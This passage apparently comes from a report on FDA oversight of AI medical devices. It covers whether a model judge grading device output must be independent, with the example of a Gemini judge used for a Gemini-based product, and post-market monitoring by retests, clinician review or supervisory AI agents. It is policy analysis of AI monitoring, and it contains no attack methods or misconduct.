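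Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance and has long argued for model judges, takes this to mean that the FDA would accept a model judge that is independent and qualified. In the quoted sentence, the FDA sets a condition for using such a judge but does not promise to accept its grades. Innolitics also advises companies to validate the judge on a sample graded by people, which is sensible but is not in the quoted sentence.

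Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving a device in return for closer monitoring after it goes on sale. The options for monitoring include repeating the benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal powers for some of this.

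If the FDA adopted the independence condition, it could rule out some convenient choices of judge. For example, a Gemini judge would probably not count as independent for a product built on Gemini, because Google develops both. The Mayo Clinic study used that arrangement.
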